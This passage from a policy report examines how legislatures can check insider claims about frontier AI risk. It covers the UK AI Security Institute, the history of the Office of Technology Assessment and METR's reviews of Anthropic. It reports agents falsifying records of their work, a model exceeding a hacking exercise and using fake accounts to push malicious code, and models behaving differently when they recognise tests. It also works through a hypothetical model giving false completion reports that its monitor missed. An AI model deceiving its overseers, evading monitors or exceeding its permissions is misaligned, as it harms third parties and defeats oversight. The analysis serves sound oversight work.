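The committee also identified weak whistleblower protection as a gap. Better protection would probably bring more insiders forward, and current employees have more recent information than people who left two years ago. But a British law would mainly help people who work in Britain. The committee noted that most developers of the most advanced models are headquartered in the United States or China, and Kokotajlo and Adler both made their claims about an American company.

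So the five weeks mostly produced a policy response, and for most of the ten gaps the committee didn't need to evaluate the insiders' claims. The statute book confirms that Britain has no law requiring AI companies to report incidents. To recommend one, an MP only has to think that serious incidents are possible, and several had happened by September. The general duty and the power to halt a model could be expensive for companies and delay useful products, so for those two it matters much more whether the danger is as great as Kokotajlo thinks. The committee had one afternoon of oral evidence, some written submissions and a series of worrying incidents to judge that by.

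The committee still has time to do better, because this report is the first from a long-term inquiry. It plans to test what companies and the government tell it against independent evidence and to return to unanswered questions.

### What AISI can do

AISI is the best-qualified public body in Britain to assess what the insiders say. It has tested frontier models since 2023, and Narayan's statement cited its finding that, since late 2024, the length of the hacking tasks that models could reliably complete had doubled every five months. At that rate the length grows about fivefold in a year, and the newest models were well ahead of the trend. Nobody has a similar measure of how fast people are getting better at controlling the models, so the statement that AI is outrunning our control of it rests partly on judgement.

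AISI also reported an incident of its own over the summer, alongside those at OpenAI and Anthropic. Its disclosure is a sign of honesty, but the incident shows that even specialist testers can fail to anticipate what an agent will do.

AISI's main weakness is that companies do not have to give it access to their models. In 2024 MPs on the science committee found that it had been unable to test some developers' models before release, despite an agreement at an international summit the previous November. Rowe reported in *MPs on AI* that they called on the next government to name any companies that had refused. Access seems to have improved. In a written answer of 3 December 2026 (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026), a Foreign Office minister told the Commons that AISI has strong relationships with developers, including Anthropic, and "continues to test the world's most capable models" before their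 release. The answer does not specify which models AISI tests, how long it gets with them or what happens if it objects.

The business committee wrote more bluntly that AISI is not a regulator and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models, disclosure of incidents, or any action when AISI and a company disagree about safety. Testers who need a company's invitation also have a reason to be tactful, as METR's investigators admitted after their six days at OpenAI.

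One argument for keeping the arrangement voluntary is that companies may show more to a friendly laboratory than to an inspector. A developer in California could also respond to a strict law by offering the minimum or releasing its model in Britain later. The committee accepted part of this argument, since it wanted to protect AISI's voluntary cooperation with companies and its ability to recruit good people. But AISI could have a legal power and still ask for cooperation first, using the power only when a company refused. In *The UK's AI Security Institute*, Taylor (2026) described AISI as treading a "delicate path" as calls for regulation grew louder.

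AISI is also part of the government. On 13 October its director gave evidence beside senior officials who answer to ministers, a setting in which it would be awkward to tell MPs that the ministers' policy is too weak. The government also has commercial and personal ties to the companies. In her letter, Onwurah complained that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, had taken a lobbying role with Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research, much of it on AI. She called this "a clear conflict of interest". Clifford did not run AISI, so this is no evidence that anyone has interfered with its tests. But David Anderson's review of bulk surveillance and the American privacy board's report on telephone records both came from people whose job was to be independent of the agencies they examined. AISI's position is closer to that of the Pentagon's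 UFO office, which had real expertise but reported to the department whose honesty was in question.

### The letter to the Prime Minister

On 29 November AISI's two directors wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham. The next day he read parts of the letter aloud to the Liaison Committee, a group of select committee chairs who question the prime minister, and his office published the letter that afternoon.

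In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), the directors warned that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They said it was "highly uncertain" how far this would go. They believed, though with great uncertainty, that on the current course AI systems "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them" (transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, Byrne, 2026).

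This statement from the government's specialists is probably the most valuable support the insiders have received in Britain, because the specialists test the models themselves and have not quarrelled with an AI company. It is also much more hedged than what the insiders said. Eleven days earlier, the business committee had written that AI is advancing faster than our ability to manage it. The specialists said only that AI could outpace human control, and that they were not sure.

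Burnham told the chairs that he had taken "considerable advice" before speaking and wanted to start a new conversation before Britain takes over the G20 presidency. He then set out four principles: humans should be able to control AI and step in when it goes wrong, developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should check how developers manage those risks, and AI should serve the public good. The letter was so well timed, and introduced the new policy so neatly, that it was presumably part of the preparation for it. Its repeated use of "highly uncertain" suggests that the directors did not simply write what would suit the announcement, but the chairs had to respond to extracts the prime minister had chosen, before most of them could have read the rest.

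Burnham also told the chairs that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined. The centre's records could confirm the count. Attacks may not have risen as steeply as reports, because people who have been reading about AI attacks are more likely to look for AI in the attacks they suffer.

Byrne told Burnham that the principles echoed his own committee's report. The prime minister said they came from AISI, other leaders and conversations with the AI companies, some of which had told him that intervention was needed. If that is right, the government acted partly because some of the companies had started to agree with their former employees on this.

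### The pages Anthropic will not show

Byrne then raised a more practical problem, which was that Anthropic had removed parts of a published METR report. The report covered how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, and it used internal data from Anthropic. Byrne had written on 27 November to ask for the full version.

Anthropic refused on 4 December. White (2026) replied for the company in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that METR had found Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at "around twice the rate" of March 2024 to October 2025. METR also estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for most of the acceleration. If so, Anthropic's progress without that help would be less than one and a half times as fast as before. Anthropic broadly agreed with these findings. This largely confirms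 one of the insiders' main factual claims, that AI already does much of the work of building better AI.

White said the redacted material was commercially sensitive and "could accelerate other AI developers". She accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work, and called this a trade-off. The concern about acceleration is a better argument than most appeals to commercial secrecy, because anyone who fears that AI is moving too fast should also be wary of publishing material that could speed it up.

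Byrne answered the same day in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026). He accepted that there was a case for keeping the material from the public, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He also took the refusal as a sign that companies put competition before safety, which doesn't follow, since keeping the methods from rivals might slow the race down. But his request for a confidential copy is sound. Anthropic refused because competitors might learn something, and giving a committee a confidential copy carries much less of that risk than publication. Anthropic could reduce it further by letting a few members read the report in a locked room, with an adviser who understands how AI research works.

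## Technical staff, security clearances and advisory offices in legislatures

If Anthropic gave Liam Byrne's committee the full METR report, someone would have to tell the MPs whether its methods were sound. A legislature can hire or borrow a specialist, appoint an adviser for a single inquiry, or pay for a permanent office of specialists. Congress funded a well-known office of this kind until 1995.

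### Committee staff and science fellows

The House of Representatives keeps no official count of its staff by office, so Petersen (2023), in *House of Representatives Staff Levels, 1977-2023*, counted the names in its telephone directories. House committees had 1,170 staff in 2023, down from 1,891 in 1977 and 2,233 in 1992. More than half of the fall since 1992 came between 1994 and 1995, when the number dropped from 1,947 to 1,258. Republicans had just won control of the House and were cutting the cost of Congress.

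These totals include lawyers, clerks and press officers. In 2023 the Energy and Commerce Committee, which covers health, energy and telecommunications, had 88 staff, and the Armed Services Committee had 56. Members' own offices had 6,680 staff, or about 15 each, but nearly half worked in the members' districts. *Senate Staff Levels, 1977-2022* (Petersen and Wolanin, 2023) reports that Senate staff have also moved from committees to personal offices. This shift weakens investigations, because committees hold subpoena power, while personal staff spend much of their time on constituents.

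There seems to be no official count of congressional staff with technical training, and telephone directories list where people work but not what they studied. A few members have technical training themselves, including Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who is a physicist, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who has a master's degree in artificial intelligence.

Many of the scientists in congressional offices are fellows placed there temporarily by outside bodies. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has run such a programme since 1973, and fellows usually stay for a year. TechCongress does the same for technologists, which the Federation of American Scientists' *I Want My OTA* (2026) calls "a good start". A fellow with recent laboratory experience could greatly help a member evaluate a claim about AI. But the House inquiry into the 737 MAX took 18 months, so a fellow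 who joined at the start and stayed for a year would have left before the report came out. A fellow also works for one office, so members on the other side of the argument may not trust the advice.

### Which staff may read secret material

Staff who handle classified information need a security clearance. Top secret is the highest of the three ordinary levels, but much intelligence material is also "sensitive compartmented information" (SCI), which requires further approval. The Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Classified Information by Congress*, updated in May 2026, sets out the rules in each chamber.

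A House member may have two cleared personal aides, but neither may have access to sensitive compartmented information (SCI). An aide who works for both a member and a committee counts as personal staff, so the same ban applies. A committee's chair decides which staff positions need clearances and must request them, so minority members formally depend on the majority's chair to get their committee aides cleared. House staff cannot get interim clearances.

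A senator may also have two cleared personal aides, and a third if the senator sits on one of five committees that handle a lot of secret material, such as Armed Services. Either party's leader can waive the limit. As in the House, committee chairs request clearances for committee staff.

Senators have tried to get their personal aides access to sensitive compartmented information (SCI). In 2019 Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed giving access to one aide for each senator who oversees sensitive programmes, but he withdrew the amendment, according to the *Primer on Congressional Staff Clearances* (2020) by POGO, a group that campaigns for government oversight. ClearanceJobs' *Senators Seek to Change Security Clearance Rules* (2021) reported a new attempt that year, with support from both parties. The Congressional Research Service now lists a ban on SCI access for House members'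 aides but none for senators' aides, so the Senate may have relaxed its rule.

The restrictions matter most to members outside the intelligence committees. A House member who hears an account like David Grusch's cannot ask a personal aide to check the compartmented parts of it. Even an aide with a clearance may be unable to help, because the House Intelligence Committee can let a visiting member read its files but refuse to admit the member's staff.

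Security clearances do little to help a committee investigate an AI company. OpenAI's logs and the missing pages of METR's report are commercial secrets, which a committee can see only with the company's consent or a subpoena.

### How the Office of Technology Assessment worked

In 1963 Senator Edward Bartlett of Alaska complained that committees too often got their expert advice from the scientists who had conceived a programme and would spend its money. Congress responded in 1972 by creating the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which worked only for Congress.

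*The Office of Technology Assessment*, a 2020 history by the Congressional Research Service, describes a board of six senators and six representatives, with equal numbers from each party, that set the office's policies and appointed its director. The chair alternated between the two chambers. The board could issue subpoenas by majority vote, which would normally require support from both parties. Federal agencies had to give the office information on request, but the law barred it from running laboratories, so it could examine other people's tests but not do its own.

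A committee chair could request a formal assessment from the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), independently or on behalf of the senior minority member or a majority of the committee. OTA's board and its director could also start one. Staff then recruited a panel of 12 to 20 outsiders, including scientists, engineers and people from industry, unions and consumer groups. These panels usually met three times to criticise the work, according to *Reassessing the Office of Technology Assessment* (Warner, 1984), a paper critical of OTA written for the conservative Heritage Foundation. As many as 100 outside reviewers might also read a draft. The final report usually set out options without recommending one.

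OTA's assessments were slow and fairly expensive. Each took one to two years, ran to 200 or 300 pages and cost about $500,000 in the early 1980s. Reppert (1988) reported in *OTA Emerges as Nonpartisan Player*, an Associated Press article, that in January 1988 OTA had 145 staff and a budget of $16.6 million, and was working on about 30 assessments at a time. Its budget reached $21.3 million in 1995, or $33.4 million in 2019 dollars. Over its lifetime, it produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents.

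OTA mostly studied technologies and was not set up to investigate individual accusations. It could not have established who removed Walter Tamosaitis from the Hanford project, but it would have been well suited to assessing whether small-tank tests could predict how the full-sized vessels would mix. In that case, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board answered the question.

### Ashton Carter's paper on missile defence

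In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan called for research into a defence that would remove the threat of nuclear missiles, an idea critics called "Star Wars". The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) expected Congress to ask about it and hired Ashton Carter, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had previously worked at OTA and became defence secretary in 2015.

Carter had the technical training and access that Senator Jay Rockefeller would lack when officials briefed him on the NSA's surveillance. According to Warner, Carter had a higher clearance than any member's personal aide and spent three days at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, where officials briefed him on a secret X-ray laser. Two senators from the Foreign Relations Committee, one from each party, asked OTA to publish his findings before a hearing in April 1984.

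Carter (1984), in *Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space*, concentrated on weapons that would destroy missiles in the "boost phase", the first few minutes of flight, while their rockets are burning. Missiles are good targets in this phase because they give off a lot of heat and still carry all their warheads. But the defender has very little time, and the attacker can reduce it further. The Soviet SS-18 burned for about five minutes. Studies for the Pentagon had found that a missile the size of the American MX could finish burning in under a minute if it carried 25 per cent less payload. It would also finish inside the atmosphere, where some of the proposed beams could not reach it.

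If a laser satellite needs five seconds to destroy each missile, it can destroy 60 during a five-minute boost phase but only ten during a 50-second one, so the defender needs six times as many satellites within range. The attacker could also shoot at the satellites, or use bombers and cruise missiles, which the system did not defend against.

Carter concluded that the chance of a perfect or near-perfect defence was "so remote" that neither the public nor the government should count on one. This conclusion combined a technical judgement with a forecast. He was more cautious about a partial defence, and thought its value depended on its purpose and on disputed theories of nuclear war. He also said nobody knew whether or when engineers could build devices with the required power and precision.

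He published all this without using classified details. He explained that the important features of the weapons followed from well-known physics, and that the designs were too vague at that stage for secret details to matter. His access was still valuable because he could tell Congress that he had seen the secret studies and that nothing in them overcame the idea's problems, whereas an outside physicist making the same argument would have had to guess what they contained.

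### The Pentagon's attack and the review

On 4 June 1984 the deputy defence secretary, William Taft, asked OTA to withdraw the paper, and the department complained of "numerous errors" and "false conclusions". The department's missile defence study team, scientists at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory and a group led by the astronomer Robert Jastrow had each written a detailed critique. The department's team was hardly neutral, since it had drawn up the research plan that Carter doubted.

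OTA director John Gibbons sent the paper and the Pentagon's criticisms to three reviewers: Charles Townes, who had won a Nobel Prize for work that led to the laser; William Perry, a former senior Pentagon official; and Glenn Kent, a retired Air Force general. All three praised the paper and advised Gibbons to keep it in print, which he did.

Warner objected that none of the reviewers was sympathetic to missile defence, though he offered evidence only about Townes. Kent's role was a further problem because Carter had thanked him in the paper's introduction for his help. The three were clearly qualified, but Gibbons chose them himself and took their advice over the telephone. Written reviews from experts chosen jointly by OTA and the Pentagon would have been much harder to dismiss.

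The paper had also not gone through the safeguards that made OTA's formal assessments credible. It was a "background paper" by one consultant, so the board did not have to approve it. It cost $29,700, $300 less than the director could spend without the board's permission. Newspapers and politicians still treated it as OTA's official view.

Critics also accused Carter of revealing secrets. He and an OTA manager had shown a draft to an Army official, who warned them that it contained sensitive material belonging to two other offices. By Warner's account, they published without getting formal clearance from either office. No public evidence shows that the paper did any damage, but the procedure was careless, and OTA and the Pentagon soon began writing a better one.

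Carter's main conclusion has held up well. In 1988, after almost two years' work, OTA finished a much larger study and concluded that a missile shield would probably "suffer a catastrophic failure" the first time anyone needed it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Says ‘Star Wars’ Wouldn’t Work*. OTA gave a different reason from Carter's, that nobody could write reliable enough software in the foreseeable future. The OTA manager who had overseen Carter's paper told Reppert that by then even the Pentagon's missile defence organisation would agree with the paper's findings. He was defending his own work, but more than 40 years after the paper came out, no country has a near-perfect defence against a large nuclear attack.

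### Why Congress stopped funding it

The dispute hurt OTA with some Republicans. Senator Jesse Helms said in 1988 that OTA was "obsessed" with proving Reagan wrong. Its first chairman had been Edward Kennedy, a Democrat, and conservatives had suspected from the start that it served his purposes. However, even Warner thought OTA controlled quality as carefully as Congress's other research agencies did, and he wanted to reform it, not close it.

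In 1995 the new Republican majority was looking for savings. Ron Packard, who chaired the House subcommittee on Congress's own budget, said the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) had "done a good job" but argued that other bodies could do the same work. A plan to keep a smaller version inside the Congressional Research Service failed, and OTA closed. Congress never repealed the law that created OTA, so it could revive the office by appropriating money and appointing a new board.

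Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House science committee, later said that too many reports arrived well after Congress had made its decision. This was probably the best practical argument against OTA. An 18-month study comes too late for a vote next month, though it can be very useful for a programme that will run for 20 years. The charge of duplication was weaker, since GAO, Congress's audit body, did not publish its first technology assessment until 2002.

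### What GAO and the Congressional Research Service can do

In 2001 Congress asked GAO for its first technology assessment, on using fingerprints and other biometrics at the border. Congress wanted results by June 2002, and GAO published them that November after consulting 35 outside experts. GAO produced 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019, about as many as OTA started in a single year. In 2019 GAO set up a larger science and technology team, with 49 analysts and plans to grow to 140, about the size of OTA's permanent staff.

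GAO has a right to see federal records, so it is a good choice for evaluating a claim about a weapons laboratory or a regulator. It generally has no such right to the records of a private company that takes no federal money, so it could study AI security in general but could not demand OpenAI's logs.

The Congressional Research Service, which has had about 600 staff in recent years, covers every subject before Congress and often answers a member's question within days. It can explain what a model evaluation is or find the published evidence for and against an insider's claim, but it does not inspect laboratories or question a company's engineers.

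Neither body fully replaced OTA. Both had fewer staff in 2019 than when OTA existed, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Congress Needs the Office of Technology Assessment*. That year the National Academy of Public Administration, in a study for Congress, recommended strengthening both and adding a small office for a congressional science adviser. Opponents of a new OTA can cite this advice, but the Academy said it had not evaluated reviving OTA, because Congress had already been building up GAO.

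### The bill of October 2026

On 29 October 2026 five House members introduced a bill to bring OTA back as the Congressional Office of Technology. The lead sponsor is Mark Takano, a California Democrat, and the other four include Foster and Obernolte. Will (2026) reported in *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway* that the office would have to answer questions within two weeks and could employ scientists and engineers on leave from universities or industry for up to a year.

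Sean Casten, an Illinois Democrat, made the most practical case for it in the sponsors' announcement, *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (Beyer, 2026). He said he could evaluate energy technologies but not cybersecurity or gene drives, which are genetic changes designed to spread through a wild population. Every member has similar gaps, and companies are eager to fill them. Moran wrote in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* (2026) that six large technology companies together employ one lobbyist for every 1.5 members of Congress. That is about 350 lobbyists, well over twice OTA's permanent staff at its largest.

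Supporters of the new office answer the charge of duplication by arguing that existing bodies leave a gap. The Federation of American Scientists' *FAS Supports the Congressional Office of Technology Improvement and Enhancement Act* argues that GAO mainly evaluates existing programmes and the Congressional Research Service has to cover every subject, while the new office would offer both quick answers and long studies of technology. This description of the gap is reasonable, though Congress could also fill it by giving GAO's team more people and a service that answers questions within two weeks.

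Two weeks is enough for some useful work. In 2024 Boeing and Sam Salehpour both cited figures close to 99 per cent for opposite conclusions about the 787, and an engineer could have explained to the senators within days how that was possible. Deciding whether the gaps were dangerous would have taken much longer. David Anderson's team needed two months to review Britain's bulk surveillance powers, even though its members already had clearances.

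The one-year appointments would bring in people with current knowledge, but an engineer on leave from an AI company may expect to return there. Classified work would also be difficult, because a visiting scientist might spend much of the year waiting for a clearance if it takes several months.

The bill sets no budget. The most recent request for a revived office was $6 million. The House approved the same sum in 2019, but Congress dropped it from the final law. In its last full year, OTA cost about $234,000 per permanent post in 2019 dollars. At that rate, $6 million would pay for about 25 posts, or fewer after adjusting for inflation since 2019. Similar bills have failed before, and this one will lapse when this Congress ends in early January unless both chambers pass it.

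### Would members use it?

Erica Goldman, who also supports the bill, argued in the Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026) that OTA closed because too few members used it. OTA had won the trust of both parties by the late 1980s, after its board stopped interfering in hiring and the choice of panels, but in her view it never became relevant enough to most members' daily work for them to defend it.

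OTA's rules may have contributed, since an ordinary member could get a briefing or a background paper but could not order a formal assessment. According to the American Institute of Physics summary *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act*, a version of the bill from the 2019–2020 Congress would have let any member request one. That change would give more members a reason to value the office, but requests from 535 members could easily overwhelm 25 staff.

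Past hearings support Goldman's argument. The committees that examined the General Electric reactors, the Hanford vessels and the 787 could have asked independent engineers for a review without any new law, but none appears to have done so.

A permanent office would still make help easier to get. A chair who wants a consultant has to find one, check for conflicts of interest and get the contract approved, usually with a hearing a few weeks away. It is much easier to call an office that already has an engineer and the trust of both parties. Congress could encourage committees to use the office by requiring them to request a short technical note before any hearing on an insider's safety claim.

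### Parliament and the Bundestag

The UK Parliament has had an in-house science office, the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, since 1989. It serves both Houses under a board of MPs, peers and outside experts. It is best known for briefings of about four pages, which its staff write after interviewing specialists and send to outside reviewers before publication. Doctoral students on short fellowships write some of them. The briefings are useful for introducing MPs to a subject. The office works mainly from published research and interviews, so it is poorly placed to settle a dispute over a company's private test results.

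Germany's parliament, the Bundestag, chose a model closer to OTA. A research institute in Karlsruhe runs its Office of Technology Assessment, founded in 1990, under contract. The Bundestag's research committee decides which studies to commission, usually by agreement between the parties, and the office hires outside experts for parts of the work. A full study often takes a year or more. These studies give German MPs more depth than a four-page briefing, and an institute outside parliament can more easily stay out of party disputes. But the office is no quicker than OTA was, so it would be little help to a committee with three weeks to prepare for testimony from a former AI company employee.

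A British select committee can appoint a specialist adviser for a particular inquiry, usually an academic paid by the day. The adviser can suggest questions, explain the answers and comment on the draft report. This is cheap and needs no new institution, but the committee depends heavily on the person it chooses. An adviser who already agrees with the chair may never raise the best objection, and a part-time adviser cannot read thousands of pages of logs.

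An adviser would suit a smaller job, such as reviewing the METR report that Byrne wants to see. One person could read it in a few days and tell the committee whether the missing pages support METR's estimate. AISI is part of the government and the Technology Advisory Panel advises the surveillance commissioner, so neither works for the committee. It would be sensible to appoint two advisers who disagree about how much AI is speeding up its own development, and ask them to write down what they both accept.

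## What checking a claim about a frontier AI model requires

An adviser who reviews METR's report on Anthropic starts with a finished analysis, but a committee that hears a new allegation from an AI company's employee has to work out which records to request and who could read them.

### An invented disclosure

Suppose an engineer who tests models at an AI company contacts a committee's staff. She says the company's new model deceives its testers. In 14 of 600 test runs in October, it reported finishing work it had not done. The company's monitor, a second AI model that reads transcripts and flags suspicious behaviour, flagged none of the 14. Managers know this but plan to release the model in six weeks, and she believes the release risks a catastrophe.

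| Claim | Records or access needed | Who could check it | Rough time | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model made 14 false reports (fact) | Transcripts and the computer's log of commands | A committee lawyer with an engineer's help | Two or three days | The log shows that the model did the work |
| The monitor flagged none, and managers knew (fact) | Alert records, monitor settings, internal messages | A committee lawyer | Up to a week | Alerts exist, or nobody told the managers |
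| The false reports were deception (technical judgement) | The same version of the model, the test instructions, its written reasoning | Two or three specialists in model evaluation | Three to six weeks | The model makes as many false reports when it expects someone to check |
| The monitor is too weak (technical judgement) | The monitor and several hundred runs with known misbehaviour | Specialists who did not build it | Two to four weeks | It catches nearly all the misbehaviour |
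| Release risks catastrophe (forecast) | Tests of dangerous abilities, details of safeguards, the company's risk assessment | Specialists in AI, security and the particular harm she fears | Months, with no final answer | The model cannot do what the catastrophe would require |

The times are rough and assume that the company hands over everything on the first day.

For the first claim, the staff would compare the model's account of its work with the computer's log. They would need a copy of the log that the model could not edit, since the agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to falsify the records of their work. The comparison is a small job if the engineer supplies the run numbers.

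Finding out whether there were other cases is much harder. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes such a search. The company first used AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three incidents in which its models had got into other organisations' systems. It missed a fourth because it had overlooked a set of transcripts, which it found only while gathering files for METR. It then scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had its model Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged, and found nothing else as serious. No committee could read that much text, but its staff could ask which transcripts the search left out.

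The 14 missed runs may also be weaker evidence against the monitor than they seem. If the monitor normally caught one false report in five, it would miss 14 in a row only about 4 per cent of the time. But if the engineer searched only the runs that the monitor had not flagged, she would have found only misses, however many false reports it had caught. A lawyer could find out by asking how she found the 14 runs.

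### From false reports to catastrophe

A false report may be an honest error rather than deception. To test for deception, specialists could give the model the same 600 tasks twice, saying the first time that a person will compare its report with the log and the second time that nobody will. Suppose it makes two false reports in the first set and 14 in the second. If the warning made no difference, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance only about once in 240 tries. Eight false reports in each set would suggest carelessness, though a deceptive model might also behave the same way in both sets if it recognised them as tests.

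To test a monitor that reads a model's transcripts, specialists could add runs with known misbehaviour and count how many it catches. They would also need to confirm that the monitor was running. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* highlights Anthropic's own disclosure that it had let agents with access to sensitive resources run unmonitored and unrestricted. Fixing that lapse requires different measures from fixing a monitor that reads a transcript and misses a lie.

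The forecast depends on several further steps. Suppose the engineer sees a 20 per cent chance that the released model will try something seriously harmful, a 10 per cent chance that it would then have the necessary skill, and a 5 per cent chance that it would then get past the safeguards. Multiplying these gives a chance of one in 1,000. A company scientist who halves each number gets one in 8,000. The committee cannot say who is right, but it can find the step on which they differ most and ask for a test of that step.

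The engineer's factual claims would not be surprising. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) found that agents working on hard tasks routinely deceived people or went beyond what the user had allowed. But METR knew of none that had sought long-term power outside artificial scenarios. Proof of 14 false reports should therefore make the committee take the engineer seriously, but only modestly raise its estimate of the chance of a catastrophe.

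### Why a fuselage is easier to check

Sam Salehpour could compare the gaps in the Boeing 787 with a written limit, but AI has no comparable standard. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, wrote that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control. She also thought companies' claims about this risk were too vague to verify or disprove.

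There is more agreement about procedure. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, a consensus is emerging that developers should publish frameworks describing how they manage risk. A committee can check whether a company followed its own framework, but this won't show whether the framework is strict enough. Common technical standards may be coming. In a written answer in the UK Parliament on 3 December, a minister said AISI would publish details of new international standards for discussion before the G20 meeting in Miami.

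Unlike a fuselage, an AI model can also recognise a test and change its behaviour. AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise, with internet access and some of the usual safeguards turned off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reported that in one case the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

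Newer models behaved better in tests, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. One explanation is that better training has made the models safer. The other is that the newer models noticed they were being tested, which would make the tests less informative. A legislator who sees only the better scores cannot tell which explanation is right.

Investigations can also take too long. The FAA took about 11 months to investigate Salehpour's claims, and the aircraft he was worried about were still flying when it finished. An AI company may replace its best model two or three times in that period. An investigation of that length could still establish whether managers ignored a warning, but its findings on the model's safety would be out of date.

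The company also holds most of the evidence. Boeing did too, but the FAA could refuse to certify its aircraft, whereas AI companies can decide who gets access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all volunteered access to internal models and non-public information for METR's pilot study. Yet in September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to AISI, according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026).

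In some ways, though, an AI model is easier to investigate than an aircraft. Software can record everything the model writes and every command it runs. Engineers can also give the same model the same task a thousand times, whereas nobody can repeat a plane crash. These advantages depend on the company keeping the logs and the old model. *The people building the most powerful AI are telling us to slow* (Carson, 2026) therefore calls for a law requiring companies to report serious incidents and preserve the underlying records.

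### What METR could conclude about Anthropic

In August 2026 Anthropic published its *Risk Report*, a long assessment of the dangers from its models. Part of the report concerns misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. This part makes eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe. It also acknowledges that models may recognise that they are being tested more often than Anthropic believes.

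METR reviewed this argument in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the work as "relatively lightweight". The reviewers relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they checked the company's case without running their own tests or searching Anthropic's logs. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions before publication.

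METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low as of July. METR reached this view mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and it gave much less weight to Anthropic's training and safeguards. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

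When outside experts agree that a model's risk is low, a committee needs to know their reasons as well as their conclusion, or it might relax too soon. If they judged the risk low because the model's abilities are limited, that argument gets weaker with each more capable model, so the committee should ask for another review when the next one arrives.

The monitoring also looked weaker to Jurkovic and colleagues than the public evidence suggested, because the internal version included examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public one. A careful reader of the public report would have been too reassured, which is a good argument for letting a committee's advisers see confidential material.

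An earlier review by METR (2026) found a simpler mistake in Anthropic's February report, which had counted one missing answer as a "no" in a staff survey about whether a model could automate research. METR also objected that the survey was too small and its questions too crude. It would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion based on the report alone, but it agreed because other evidence showed that the model could not automate research. A committee clerk with the survey forms could have found the missing answer, but it took a specialist to know about the other evidence.

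More time and access improve an estimate but don't remove the uncertainty. To study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. It estimated a speed-up of about two times but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three. When it included other developers' models, the figure was 1.4.

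METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also very uncertain about it. The missing pages may therefore not settle the question even if Liam Byrne's committee gets them, but an adviser could still use them to check whether METR's interpretation was reasonable.

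### How far specialists agree

METR and Anthropic agree that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but they agree less about how close those models came to being dangerous. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further and said that a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" seemed to have been crossed. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes her and also reports that Ryan Greenblatt, her fellow investigator at OpenAI, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

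Disagreement about which safety research is worth doing can be wider still. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to score research proposals written by an AI model. Four researchers scored each set separately, discussed their differences in pairs and then revised their scores. The study measured agreement by comparing a researcher's preference between two proposals with the other pair's scores, so that agreement reached through discussion would not count.

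Before any discussion, the researchers agreed 53 per cent of the time, when chance would give 50. Among the judgements they still held with strong confidence after discussion, agreement was 68 per cent. Agreement was 77 per cent on the 92 comparisons in the final benchmark, but these are the clearer cases, because the benchmark leaves out those where the researcher scored the two proposals less than two points apart on a five-point scale.

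Some of the disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because someone had misread the proposal. One commenter on the version of *TASTE* posted to the forum LessWrong doubted that the judges had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The objection is reasonable, and researchers with a week for each proposal might agree more often.

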